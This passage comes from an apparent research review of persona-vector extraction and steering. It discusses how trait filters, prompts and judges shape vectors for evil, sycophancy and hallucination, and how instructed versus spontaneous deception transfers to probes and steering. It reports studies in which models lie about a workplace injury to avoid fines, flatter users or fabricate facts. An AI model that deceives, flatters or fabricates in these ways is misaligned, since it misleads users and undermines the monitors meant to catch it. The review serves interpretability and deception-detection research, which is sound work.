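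A researcher could also check how the vector relates to refusal. The filter removes refusals from the positive group, so it should turn the vector away from the refusal direction. But a negative cosine with that direction doesn't by itself show that the filter worked. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, the persona vector has cosines of −0.18 and −0.28 with the refusal direction in the two models, while the cosines for random directions are below 0.05 in size. The filter can have contributed very little to these negative cosines, because the activations come from the last prompt token, before the response begins. Only the difference between the filtered and unfiltered vectors would show the filter's effect.

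### Different vectors from the same filtered responses

Heyman and Vandeputte used the standard persona-vector data and compared several ways of turning it into a steering method. They dropped low-scoring responses, using essentially the usual cut-offs for trait and coherence. They reasoned that a method should learn from cases where the prompt worked, and might then outperform the prompt itself. They report no results for unfiltered data.

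The table gives trait scores at a coherence of 80, averaged over evil, sycophancy and hallucination. All four methods steer only the response tokens, at a single layer.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 46.1 | 49.8 | 74.8 |
| Vector trained to make the prompted responses more likely | 64.8 | 87.7 | 70.9 |
| Vector trained to reproduce the prompt's effect on activations | 78.1 | 87.9 | 73.5 |
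| The same, with a strength that varies by token | 91.8 | 99.1 | 87.2 |

The first three methods add one fixed vector with equal strength at every response token, so they differ only in how Heyman and Vandeputte obtained the vector. In the two Llama models, the trained vectors steer far better than difference in means, by up to 38 points, but in Qwen2.5-7B difference in means is slightly ahead. These gaps arose although every method learned from filtered responses, so even a perfect filter wouldn't make difference in means a strong method in the Llama models.

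The third method is especially relevant to instruction artifacts because it trains the vector to reproduce the activations the model has when it reads the response with the steering prompt in place. The vector captures whatever the prompt adds to those activations, including any part unrelated to the trait, yet it steers as well as difference in means or much better. A higher trait score at equal coherence is therefore no evidence that a vector contains less of the instruction. If a filtered vector beat a purely prompted one on this measure, the advantage could come from either the trait component or the instruction component.

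Varying the strength by token adds another 11 to 14 points. Heyman and Vandeputte found that the sycophancy prompt has the strongest effect at sentence boundaries and at points where the reply could either become sycophantic or not. A trait filter can't select these tokens because it keeps or drops whole responses.

### Why scores from different papers can't replace the test

A steering score for filtered vectors from one paper can't be reliably compared with a score for unfiltered vectors from another, because the other choices behind the scores can easily matter more than the filter. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same difference-in-means vectors from Heyman and Vandeputte scored 74.8 at a coherence of 80 but only 34.8 at the coherence of ordinary prompted responses, so the coherence target alone made a difference of 40 points.

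Even when two papers both filter, the one with the stricter coherence requirement can report higher trait scores. Perin and colleagues' scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct average 46.5 over the same three traits, at a coherence of 70 or above. Heyman and Vandeputte got 49.8 with difference in means, although they held coherence to 80, which should have made high trait scores harder to reach. The gap is small and could come from the evaluation questions, the sampling or how finely each team searched for the best steering strength. A gap this size between one paper's filtered vector and another's unfiltered vector would be just as hard to interpret.

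The choice of traits also matters. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) used the same filtering rule, with the usual trait cut-off of 50, for 36 preferences about writing style. They tuned the layer and strength for each vector and required an average coherence of at least 75. In both models, vectors for bullet points and a formal tone were among the ten most effective, while vectors for rhyme and screenplay format were among the ten least effective.

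They also found that many vectors lost much of their effect when the model had to write summaries or emails instead of answering extraction-style questions. A paper that tests its vectors on extraction questions will therefore tend to report higher scores than one that tests them on a new task. Subbiah and colleagues picked settings by trying many combinations on five questions each. A vector that gets a longer search has more chances of a lucky result, so a filter test should give the filtered and purely prompted vectors the same search.

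Scores also depend on the judge model. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, their dialogue vector raised evil on dialogue prompts from 1.3 to about 20. When they used DeepSeek-V4-Flash for both filtering and grading, the steered score was 47.8. The two dialogue vectors pointed in nearly the same direction, so most of this difference probably came from the grading. Switching to DeepSeek-V4-Flash also moved the dialogue vector from the weakest of the three formats to the strongest, averaged over all test prompts.

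### How much the format of elicitation matters

The cosines below 0.5 between vectors from different kinds of text come from the same study. Its design is useful here because the trait, the model and the filtering rule stayed the same while the way of eliciting evil changed. All three formats involve text for the base model OLMo-3-7B to continue:

- **Descriptions** state that a character called Alex wants to cause harm, and then begin a sentence about what Alex would do in some situation.
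- **Dialogues** show short exchanges in which Alex gives cruel advice, followed by a new exchange that stops just before Alex speaks.
- **Stories** give examples of fiction about malicious people, followed by a neutral scenario to continue.

The matching negative versions describe or show harmless behavior. Only the descriptions state the trait outright. In the other two formats, the model has to infer it from examples.

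The next table shows how much each vector raised the evil score on test prompts in each format. Without steering, the scores were between 1.3 and 1.9. The last column gives the average coherence of the steered text.

| Source of the vector | On descriptions | On dialogues | On stories | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | +11.2 | +21.5 | +6.7 | 56.0 |
| Dialogues | +8.8 | +18.8 | +3.7 | 70.7 |
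| Stories | +7.7 | +25.5 | +5.8 | 71.6 |
| All three combined | +9.0 | +20.1 | +8.3 | 64.4 |

Moskvoretskii and colleagues rescaled all the vectors to the same length and steered with them at the same strength. At that strength, the description and story vectors raised evil by about the same amount overall, but the description vector damaged the text much more. At equal coherence, the story vector would probably raise evil more.

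In OLMo-3-7B, the vector extracted from a format was not always the best one for steering it. On dialogues, for example, the story vector had the largest effect. In a second base model, Apertus-8B, the vector extracted from each of the three formats was the most effective on prompts in that format. The format itself should mostly cancel in the subtraction, because the positive and negative groups share it. The remaining difference is probably the particular way the model is evil in descriptions, dialogues or stories.

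Moskvoretskii and colleagues had a language model sort the steered responses into four kinds of evil, taken from the psychologist Roy Baumeister: harm as a means to an end, retaliation for a wounded ego, harm in the service of an ideal, and sadism. Harm as a means to an end was the most common with every vector. In OLMo-3-7B, the description vector produced more retaliation for a wounded ego, while the dialogue vector produced more idealistic harm and very little sadism. In Apertus-8B, however, the dialogue vector produced more sadism, so these patterns don't seem to hold across models. The sorting is also uncertain, because the researchers checked it against human labels that included only six cases of sadism and two of wounded ego.

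Still, the result suggests that the filter doesn't separate these kinds, because a judge that scores responses for evil rates them all highly. The filter keeps whichever kind the prompts elicit, so two filtered vectors for "evil" can represent different mixtures of the four kinds.

Some of the distance between the vectors may be noise. The paper gives the sample size as 100 generations per persona in one place and as ten generations for each of 100 prompts, or 1,000, in another. Since 14% of the dialogue pairs passed the filter, the dialogue vector could be computed from about 14 pairs or about 140. If the data are as noisy as in the earlier example, where 100 pairs give a cosine of 0.9 with the true direction, 140 pairs would give about 0.93 and 14 would give about 0.62. With 14 pairs, much of the disagreement between formats could be sampling error.

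### Instructions and answers as separate sources

Joschka Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compares seven ways of prompting Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behavior and personality. In four, the prompt includes an answer, such as "A" or "B", and activations are recorded at that answer. In the other three, the prompt stops before the answer and activations are recorded at its last token. Each group has one prompt with an instruction, one with five worked examples and one with both. The fourth prompt with an answer has neither.

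Two of these prompt types isolate the components that a persona vector mixes. When only an answer is included, the positive and negative examples have identical prompts and differ only in what the model appears to have chosen. If the examples include an instruction but no answer, the only difference is what the model has been told to do.

Vectors from different prompt types had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. The lowest value was 0.25 among types with an answer and 0.32 among types without one, so the 0.07 must come from a pair with one type from each group. We can't attribute that low value to instructions alone, because the token position changed too. Braun points out that a model about to choose an answer is doing something different from a model that has just given one.

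Despite these differences, no prompt type steered clearly better than the others. The same sets of questions tended to be easy or hard to steer whichever prompt type the vector came from, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs. The effects agreed much less on individual questions, and some were negatively correlated. Two vectors can therefore have the same average effect while helping on different questions, so a comparison of filtered and purely prompted vectors should report results both by question and on average.

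The thesis also reports that some very stable vectors steered no better than the rest. When the examples had an instruction and no answer, vectors from only ten pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the full vector for most sets of questions. Vectors from answers alone needed far more data to become this stable, probably because the instruction is the same in every example and adds the same component each time. If a persona vector hardly changes between random samples of responses, the constant part may well come from the prompt.

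### The filter next to the format

The retention rates from OLMo-3-7B allow a rough comparison of the filter's effect with the format's. The table applies the earlier limit on how far filtering can turn a vector, and assumes that the average kept pair and the average dropped pair differ by no more than the length of the filtered vector. This assumption holds, for example, if failed responses to the evil prompt look just like responses to the harmless one.

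| Format | Pairs that pass | Lowest possible cosine, filtered and unfiltered |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 72% | 0.96 |
| Stories | 28% | 0.69 |
| Dialogues | 14% | 0.51 |

These are worst cases, and the true cosines could all be close to 1. For descriptions, the filter can rotate the vector by at most about 16 degrees, while a change of format rotated it by more than 60. If a model usually follows its prompts, work on how to elicit evil would probably improve the evil vector more than work on the filter. For dialogues, the filter could rotate the vector by almost as much as a change of format, so it is unclear which has the larger effect.

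The filter also changes the mix of formats when a researcher pools responses from several. Moskvoretskii and colleagues made their combined vector from all the responses that passed. If they generated equally many in each format, descriptions make up about 63% of the pool, stories 25% and dialogues 12%. Without the filter, each format would contribute a third. The combined vector therefore leans toward descriptions, the format the model followed most easily and the one whose vector damaged coherence most. Averaging the three formats' vectors with equal weights would avoid this imbalance.

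## What a high score shows for evil, sycophancy and hallucination

The trait filter usually applies a cut-off of 50 to every trait, but what a passing score shows depends on the trait, partly because models show some traits without any prompting. On Perin and colleagues' evaluation questions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an average trait score of 0.00 for evil, 17.03 for hallucination and 81.08 for optimism before any steering. If a response scores above 50 under an evil prompt, the prompt almost certainly caused it, whereas a response under an optimism prompt would probably have scored that high anyway.

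The same text can also have different causes. Each row of the table represents two invented responses with identical wording. A judge that receives only the question and the response has no basis for scoring them differently.

| Trait | Question and response | One cause | Another cause | Trait score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | A user wants a colleague's promotion. "Tell the boss she fakes her expenses, then enjoy watching her pack." | The model plays a villain because its system prompt says to. | Training on cruel advice has left the model recommending harm unprompted. | 92 |
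| Sycophancy | A user says books are better than films. "You're absolutely right, nothing beats a good book!" | The model agrees with whatever the user says. | The model prefers books whoever is asking. | 60 |
| Hallucination | A user asks when the composer Louise Farrenc died. "She died in Lyon in 1868." | The model knows it was 1875 but follows an instruction to invent facts. | The model doesn't know and guesses. | 90 |

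### Evil: open malice and quiet harm

For evil, the filter removes refusals and kind answers, but it also favors open malice, which is part of the judge's definition of evil. The scoring prompt that Izawa and colleagues reproduce also states that evil responses may express satisfaction at human pain.

Calm but harmful advice, such as the claim that methamphetamine withdrawal needs no professional support, expresses no hatred, so a judge that follows its instructions closely should give it a low evil score. If a model with an evil system prompt gave this kind of advice, the filter would probably drop the response, although it is arguably more worrying than an openly hateful one.

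This is an inference from the wording of the scoring prompt, and real judges may be more flexible. When Izawa and colleagues had three people each compare ten pairs of responses for evil, they agreed with the judge in 26 of the 30 comparisons, the lowest rate among six traits. But each pair contained one response scoring above 80 and one scoring between 10 and 30, so the results provide little evidence about harmful responses near the cut-off. Scoring the dropped responses separately for harm and malice would be a more useful check.

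### Why filtered evil vectors steer weakly

A vector extracted from responses that all have high trait scores may still raise trait scores only slightly. Perin and colleagues steered with each filtered vector at five strengths and reported the highest average trait score that kept average coherence at 70 or above. The last column shows the trait score when a system prompt asked for the trait and no steering was applied.

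| Model | Trait | No steering | Steering | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Evil | 0.00 | 14.06 | 95.42 |
| | Hallucination | 17.03 | 61.51 | 97.53 |
| | Sycophancy | 3.60 | 63.86 | 92.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Evil | 0.00 | 8.58 | 69.85 |
| | Hallucination | 11.46 | 88.96 | 79.94 |
| | Sycophancy | 4.35 | 90.46 | 64.72 |

In Qwen, steering produced more hallucination and sycophancy than the system prompts did, but far less evil. It would be easy to blame the filter for keeping the wrong evil responses. However, the same responses produced much more evil when Perin and colleagues used them differently. Instead of adding a vector to the residual stream, they edited the weight matrix *W* that produces the attention output in several layers. For an input *x*, the edited matrix gives:

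$$W'x = Wx + \alpha\,(q \cdot x)\,\bar v$$

Here *v̄* is the persona vector for that attention output, rescaled to length 1, and *q* is a fixed list of numbers computed from *W* and its average input. The amount added along *v̄* therefore depends on the input at each token, whereas ordinary steering adds the same amount at every token.

With this edit, the evil score rose to 63.26 in Llama and 61.96 in Qwen, with coherence just above 70. Fine-tuning the models on the evil responses that passed the filter raised it to 95.62 and 74.45. So models can learn a lot of evil from those responses, and at least part of the weakness comes from how ordinary steering uses them. The edit also changed six layers in Llama and eight in Qwen, while ordinary steering changed only one. But when Perin and colleagues restricted both methods to layer 16 of Llama, the edit still gave a better trade-off between trait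 scores and general knowledge.

The coherence requirement also seems to limit evil more than the other traits. In Qwen, the best strength was 1.0 for evil and 2.0 for both hallucination and sycophancy. In Llama, it was 0.8 for evil, 1.0 for hallucination and 1.2 for sycophancy. These multiples aren't strictly comparable, because the vectors may differ in length. The strengths tested in Qwen were 0.5 apart, so a value between 1.0 and 1.5 might have produced more evil. Evil text can be coherent, since responses to the evil system prompts averaged about 90 for coherence in both models.

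Safety training is another plausible explanation, but it can't be the only one. Izawa and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct toward several traits while using a negative prompt to elicit the opposite, and averaged the best trait scores at coherence levels of 80 and above. When they added the vector at the usual point in the residual stream, after the MLP, evil reached 14.3 and humor only 17.8, although developers don't train models to refuse jokes. Adding it after attention instead raised the scores to 22.3 and 29.6.

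The judge's scores may also understate the effect, since a steered answer that recommends harm without hatred should score low. A few answers can be extremely evil even when the average is 14. Perin and colleagues report that middling averages often come from a mix of questions that bring out the trait strongly and questions that barely do.

The filter could still contribute. If the kept responses are very theatrical, adding their average may push the model into melodrama that becomes incoherent before it becomes harmful. Perin and colleagues don't report results for an unfiltered vector, which would test this. But the weight edit achieved so much with the same responses that the method of steering probably matters more than the filter.

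### Sycophancy: agreement and praise

The scoring prompt for sycophancy covers agreement, praise and validation together, so a reply can score highly if it flatters the user while giving the right answer, or if it endorses a false claim without flattery. The five positive prompts are similarly mixed, with one calling for frequent flattery and another for opinions that match the user's.

Models seem to represent these behaviors separately. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, distinguished three of them:

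- **Sycophantic agreement** means repeating a user's false claim, such as that 18 − 12 = 5.
- **Genuine agreement** means repeating a user's claim when it is true.
- **Sycophantic praise** means flattering the user ("You are brilliant"), whether or not the claim is true.

They used only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, so that they wouldn't mistake ignorance for deference. They then built labeled examples from arithmetic problems and simple facts, recorded the activations at the end of the sentence, and computed a difference in means for each behavior.

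The directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in the early layers of Qwen3-30B. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat in later layers. The praise direction's similarity to both stayed below 0.2 throughout.

Steering mostly changed each behavior independently of the others. The table gives average changes across layers, in percentage points. A layer counts as selective if steering there changed the intended behavior by at least 3 points and at least three times as much as the largest side effect.

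| Model | Steered behavior | Intended change | Largest side effect | Share of layers that are selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.63 | 1.02 | 54% |
| | Genuine agreement | 8.67 | 0.40 | 31% |
| | Praise | 9.34 | 0.42 | 35% |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.40 | 1.51 | 25% |
| | Genuine agreement | 4.13 | 0.24 | 17% |
| | Praise | 3.86 | 0.00 | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.09 | 0.55 | 41% |
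| | Genuine agreement | 7.55 | 2.20 | 28% |
| | Praise | 38.75 | 7.89 | 63% |

The steering results are evidence against the idea that these directions track truth rather than deference. Sycophantic agreement does end in a false statement and genuine agreement in a true one, but a direction for falsehood should make the model contradict users who are right. Steering toward sycophantic agreement hardly changed how often the model agreed with those users.

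The separation was weaker on harder material. On questions about popular misconceptions, Vennemeyer and colleagues report selectivity, the ratio of the intended change to the largest side effect, of 4.5 for sycophantic agreement, 2.9 for genuine agreement and 14.3 for praise. In their tests where a user keeps pressing a false belief, steering toward sycophantic agreement made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for genuine agreement. But the number of times the model changed its position rose by similar amounts with the two vectors, 0.14 and 0.10.

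A persona vector for sycophancy can mix these behaviors and still steer well. Vennemeyer and colleagues point out that a difference in means computed from mixed examples still overlaps with each component. As with the different kinds of evil, different mixtures can score equally high, so Qwen's score of 90.46 after steering doesn't show whether the model became more willing to endorse false claims or mainly more flattering.

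### Testing both sides of an opinion

Steering away from sycophancy can lower the sycophancy score just by making a model disagree more. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested for this by presenting Llama-3-8B-Instruct with both sides of 25 topics in separate conversations. For example, the user might say that the Earth is flat in one conversation and that it is round in another. A model that agrees with both sides is probably deferring to the user.

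A single reply can look sycophantic when the model shares the user's opinion. The model agreed 90% of the time when the user said books are better than movies, but it disagreed about as often when the user preferred movies, so it seems to have had a stable preference for books.

Buchan's vector was the average activation before the model disagreed minus the average before it agreed, taken at the last prompt token in layer 8. Adding it reduced sycophantic agreement far more than factual agreement. Agreement on the sycophantic topics started at 93.2% and fell by 88.9%, while agreement with well-established facts, such as that the Earth is round, started at 95.7% and fell by 14.3%. In a breakdown by category, the fall for such facts was 20%.

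The sycophancy depended on the main experiment's instruction to answer as a friend having a casual conversation. With a neutral prompt, agreement on the sycophantic topics was only 5% before steering. Although this left almost no sycophancy to remove, steering at half the main strength cut agreement with true statements from 100% to 70%, compared with a 3% reduction under the casual prompt.

These results seem to conflict with Vennemeyer and colleagues' clean separation of agreement with users who are right from agreement with users who are wrong, but the two studies built their vectors differently. Buchan contrasted all agreement with all disagreement, while Vennemeyer and colleagues labeled each agreement by whether the user was right. Layer 8 may also be too early to separate the two kinds of agreement, although Buchan found a similar lack of specificity at layer 16. Buchan studied only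 one model in detail, and the same kind of steering had little effect on Mistral-7B-Instruct.

Buchan's vector is not a persona vector and no trait filter was used, but the usual judge has the same difficulty with opinions because it scores a single reply to a user who holds one view. A better filter for sycophancy would repeat the question with the user taking the opposite view, and keep a response only if the model agreed with the user both times. For factual claims, it could also check that the model gives the right answer when the user expresses no opinion. This filter would at least double the number of responses needed.

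### Hallucination: inventing facts and not knowing them

The definition of hallucination depends on the model being uncertain, but the judge receives neither the correct answer nor any information about the model's knowledge. It has to rely on its own knowledge and on how invented the details look, so a high score is at best evidence that the text is fabricated.

The coherence check could interfere with hallucination, because its instructions reserve a score of 100 for responses with no hallucinations, although they also allow a completely incorrect answer to score 100. The conflict seems harmless in practice, since Perin and colleagues' prompted hallucinations had average coherence scores of 90.74 in Llama and 94.81 in Qwen.

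The cause of the fabrication is harder to determine. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) defines lying as giving a false answer when the model knows the truth and has been told to mislead or given a reason to. By this definition, one of the two identical answers about Louise Farrenc is a lie and the other is a hallucination, but the trait filter would keep both if they came from a positive prompt.

Ordinary errors have mixed causes too. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) retested factual questions that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly, varying the wording, instructions and sampling settings. For 62% of these questions, at least one variation produced the right answer. For 36%, every answer was confidently wrong, which suggests the models lacked the fact or couldn't retrieve it. For the remaining 2%, the models never answered correctly but expressed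 uncertainty at least once. The 62% probably includes some lucky guesses, since a single correct answer was enough.

When Kim and colleagues added an instruction that allowed the models to say "I don't know", the share of confidently wrong responses fell from 36% to 4%, and the share of uncertain responses rose from 2% to 32%. Many apparent fabrications therefore depended on whether the prompt allowed the model to say it didn't know. The hallucination prompts control the same permission, because the positive prompts tell the model to make up a plausible answer when it doesn't have one, and the negative prompts tell it to acknowledge its limits.

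Both groups of responses answer the same questions, so the model lacks the same information in each, and activations related to lacking it should mostly cancel. The vector would then track whether the model invents an answer or admits uncertainty. A monitor using it might miss a model that confidently states something false without registering any uncertainty.

Filtering can bring some of the effect of not knowing an answer back into the hallucination vector. Suppose the model knows the answers to half of the questions. Under the positive prompt, it still answers many of these correctly, so only 30% of responses to known questions pass the filter, compared with 95% for unknown ones. Under the negative prompt, all responses to known questions pass, but only 80% of those to unknown questions do, because the model sometimes hallucinates anyway. Unknown questions then make up 76% of the positive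 group and 44% of the negative group. If the difference in activations between unknown and known questions is the same under both prompts, this imbalance adds 32% of that difference to the vector.

That might even help a monitor detect ordinary hallucinations, but only because of the questions that happened to be in the set. To get a vector for invention alone, a researcher could use only questions the model can't answer, or filter responses in matched pairs.

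Whether the model knows the answer also matters for correcting hallucinations. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) separated errors that three models made despite knowing the answer from errors due to missing knowledge. Steering reduced the first kind by up to 22%, but the second by less than 8%. A vector can't supply a fact the model never learned. It could still make the model admit that it doesn't know. The usual judge would count that as an improvement, but *HACK* counted any answer other than the correct one as a hallucination.

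Even fabrication with an obvious motive isn't always deliberate. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) tested whether models trained to persuade could recognize their own fabricated claims when asked either directly or in the persuasive setting where they had made them. The models recognized fabrications less reliably in the persuasive setting, and they became worse at it as training progressed. Some of their false claims therefore looked strategic even though the models failed to identify them as false. However, these tests relied on the models' answers, which may not reveal everything their activations represent.

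No published study seems to directly compare instructed fabrication with natural hallucination inside a model. Luikham's work on instructed and spontaneous deception is related, but it concerns cases where the model has a reason to mislead.

Perin and colleagues' weight edits provide some indirect evidence that the filtered responses contain information relevant to some ordinary errors as well as instructed ones. On a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, adding the hallucination edit lowered Qwen's accuracy from 47.98% to 28.27%, and subtracting it raised accuracy to 52.75%. Llama's accuracy moved in the same directions but by less than 3 points. But the test lists the correct answer among the options, so it doesn't measure what happens when the model lacks the fact altogether.

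The hallucination edit also reduced evil and sycophancy. When Perin and colleagues subtracted it from Qwen, the evil score under evil prompts fell from 69.85 to 0.02, and the sycophancy score under sycophancy prompts fell from 64.72 to 6.61. Subtracting the evil edit reduced the hallucination score under hallucination prompts only from 79.94 to 69.79. One possible reason is that the hallucination vector contains a general component for following unusual system prompts, which the filter would not remove. But the hallucination edit was also stronger and covered more layers than the evil edit, so it may have disrupted more of the model's behavior.

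A direct comparison would be fairly simple. A researcher could use Kim and colleagues' rephrasing test to separate questions the model can sometimes answer from those it never can, then compute one vector from wrong answers to each group and another from prompted hallucinations. *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (2026) uses a similar design to compare creativity with hallucination, with an unrelated direction for positive and negative movie reviews as a control. If the prompted vector resembled only the vector for errors made despite knowledge, a high hallucination score during extraction would be poor evidence that the prompted vector could detect guesses made from ignorance.

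## Filtered vectors and uninstructed behavior

The trait filter would be most useful if it made instructed responses yield a vector that also detects the trait in spontaneous responses, which show or lack the trait without being instructed to do either. Testing this requires spontaneous responses. The most direct evidence concerns deception. Luikham extracted directions from both instructed and spontaneous deception in the same model, but did not apply the filter to the instructed responses.

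### Scenarios that tempt a model

Many experiments on spontaneous behavior use system prompts that come close to instructing the behavior. In one of Luikham's spontaneous scenarios, the model compiles safety logs for a factory. According to the system prompt, a failed guard on a press led to a worker's injury, and reporting this will bring a stop-work order and heavy fines. The user then asks whether a guard failure caused an injury. The prompt doesn't tell the model to lie, but it includes the fines only to give the model a reason to do so.

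*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that a model may take such a scenario as a cue to play a deceptive character. It also finds that a prompt can apparently change what a model believes, in which case a false answer may be sincere. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice receives no instruction to deceive, but it has probably learned a reflex rather than an aim of misleading Alice.

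If a tempting scenario puts the model into a role, the spontaneous vector contains some of the same artifacts as the instructed one. Part of any similarity between the two vectors would then come from role-playing rather than from the trait.

Instructions also change how often models lie and what kinds of lies they tell. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), Gemini-2.5-Flash lied in 9.38% of cases when it had only an incentive and in 87.50% when told to deceive. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the rates were 53.12% and 85.94%. Uninstructed lies less often involved invented policies, omissions, false dead ends or coercion. The instructed prompt also assigned a deceptive role and gave worked examples, so the instruction alone may not explain these differences. Still, a filter that scores deception in general would keep the instructed mix of lies,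 which differs from the mix a monitor would have to detect in use.

### Luikham's two datasets

Luikham gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scenarios that stated a fact, each followed by a question about it. In the instructed dataset, the system prompt told the model to answer honestly, to deceive by fabrication (asserting false content) or to deceive by omission (withholding relevant information). All three versions of the prompt began with the same definitions of deception, which should mostly cancel in the subtraction. In the spontaneous dataset, the scenario contained an incentive to deceive but no instruction.

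The labeling methods also differed. Luikham labeled the instructed responses by their system prompt, without checking what the model had written. For the spontaneous responses, GPT-4.1 mini rated each kind of deception from 0 to 3 and judged whether the response was honest overall. A deceptive response stayed in the dataset only if one kind was rated higher than all the others. Luikham then balanced the numbers of honest and deceptive responses.

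The instructed direction therefore relies on prompting alone, while a judge selected the responses used for the spontaneous one. The study has no filtered instructed vector, the kind most persona-vector papers use. Differences between the two directions could come from the instructions, the labeling, the scenarios or some combination of these. The scenarios could contribute because the model gave only one response to each prompt, so the spontaneous direction compares scenarios in which the model gave in to temptation with others in which it didn't.

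The two directions overlapped substantially only over the response tokens, where their cosine similarities at layer 35 of 80 were 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission. At the last prompt token, the similarities were 0.052 and 0.008.

### Detecting deception across the two settings

Luikham also trained probes to separate deceptive from honest responses. The table gives each probe's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on deceptive and on honest responses. It also gives the AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random deceptive response higher than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 on both.

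| Training data | Test data | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.980 | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.934 | 0.981 |
| Instructed, last prompt token | Spontaneous | 0.893 | 0.918 |

The perfect score in the first row means little, because a probe can get it by recognizing the instruction. The last row shows the best result for instructed probes on spontaneous deception. Their score of 0.893 is close to the 0.934 for spontaneous probes, but they missed twice as many deceptive responses, an average of 18% over three runs compared with 9%. Both wrongly flagged about 3% to 4% of honest responses.

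The gap was much wider when the probes classified the kind of deception. Probes trained on instructed responses correctly labeled 99.5% of honest spontaneous responses, but only 16.4% of spontaneous fabrications and 39.3% of spontaneous omissions. Probes trained on spontaneous responses correctly labeled all instructed fabrications and 92% of instructed omissions.

The best instructed probe used activations from the last prompt token. These come before the response, so a trait filter could have changed the probe's training data only by dropping whole prompts. Instructed probes trained on response tokens, where a filter could also drop individual responses, transferred less well.

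Luikham suggests two explanations for the asymmetry. Spontaneous deception may leave subtler traces, so a probe that learns to detect them also detects the obvious ones. Or the judge's labels may be noisier than labels taken from the prompt, which could make a probe less likely to rely on features of one setting. Applying the usual filter to the instructed responses wouldn't test the second explanation very well, because every remaining deceptive response would come from a prompt with an instruction to deceive, and that instruction would still separate the two groups perfectly.

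### Steering across the two settings

For the steering tests, Luikham added each direction at every token in layers 19 to 32. The main results below use directions from the last prompt token at a strength of +1.0. Scores run from 0 to 100.

| Prompt | Kind of deception | No steering | Instructed direction | Spontaneous direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting scenario | Fabrication | 6.2 | 84.8 | 45.9 |
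| | Omission | 49.7 | 75.5 | 87.8 |
| Instruction to be honest | Fabrication | 0.0 | 78.3 | 22.4 |
| | Omission | 1.1 | 82.1 | 80.9 |

The instructed direction produced much more fabrication, but in tempting scenarios the spontaneous direction produced more omission. With random directions of the same strength, fabrication in those scenarios was between 3.9 and 7.3, and omission was between 37.1 and 51.7.

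The two directions were nearly perpendicular at the last prompt token in layer 35, so a component they share may not explain these results. That layer lies just outside the steered layers, and the overlap may have been larger where the steering took place. But if it was similar there, two almost unrelated directions can both make the model deceive, and successful steering across settings doesn't require a shared component.

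The directions from response tokens are more relevant for judging the filter, because filtering does very little at the last prompt token. In tempting scenarios at +1.0, the instructed and spontaneous response-token directions raised fabrication to almost the same level, 41.0 and 40.8. They raised omission to 70.6 and 77.8, and the spontaneous direction lowered coherence more. The instructed direction's large advantage for fabrication in these scenarios thus appeared only at the last prompt token. When the prompt told the model to be honest, the advantage was large at response tokens too, with fabrication scores of 67.2 for the instructed direction and 20.4 for the spontaneous one.

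Steering away from deception gives better evidence that instructed and spontaneous deception share something. At a strength of −1.0, the instructed response-token directions reduced fabrication in tempting scenarios from 6.2 to 2.0 and omission from 49.7 to 26.3. The spontaneous directions raised fabrication to 20.4 and omission to 55.2 on their own prompts, although they reduced both at half the strength. Some of this probably reflects damage to the model, since both fabrication directions increased its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts ordinary text, about nine- or tenfold at −1.0.

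Because the model rarely fabricated without steering, Luikham also separately analyzed only the tempting scenarios where it had. Steering away from fabrication with directions from the last prompt token made 96.55% of these responses honest for the instructed direction and 86.2% for the spontaneous one. These percentages match 28 and 25 out of 29 scenarios, which are too few to rank the two directions. Random directions made 35% of the responses honest on average, so many of the fabrications were easy to change.

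All these scores depend on the judge. A human rater scored 120 responses and agreed with the judge in 85% of cases on whether fabrication reached 50, and in 82% for omission. Agreement was about 86% without steering or at moderate strengths, but 73% at the strongest setting, where the text had degraded. The judge also gave broken text higher coherence scores than the human did, averaging 49.8 against the human's 24.3 on responses that the judge scored below 90.

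In most disagreements about omission, the judge either gave a response a low omission score because it also contained a fabrication or penalized an answer for leaving out details the user didn't need. The human rated only one of the 120 responses deceptive when the judge did not on either measure. However, this check covered only the 0-to-100 scores used to evaluate steering. The spontaneous training data came from separate 0-to-3 ratings, which Luikham did not validate against human labels.

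### How many instructed responses a filter could drop

The average scores limit how much the missing filter could have changed the instructed directions. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100 with an average of *m*, and a share *f* of responses scores below 50. The average is highest if those responses score almost 50 and all others score 100, so:

$$m \le 50f + 100(1-f) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f \le \frac{100-m}{50}$$

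Llama averaged 92.8 for fabrication when told to fabricate and 80.2 for omission when told to omit, so a cut-off of 50 would drop at most 14% of the fabrication responses and 40% of the omission responses. A second set of results in the same study gives averages of 91.0 and 79.9 without steering, which would raise the fabrication limit to 18% and leave the omission limit at about 40%. The real shares could be much lower, even zero.

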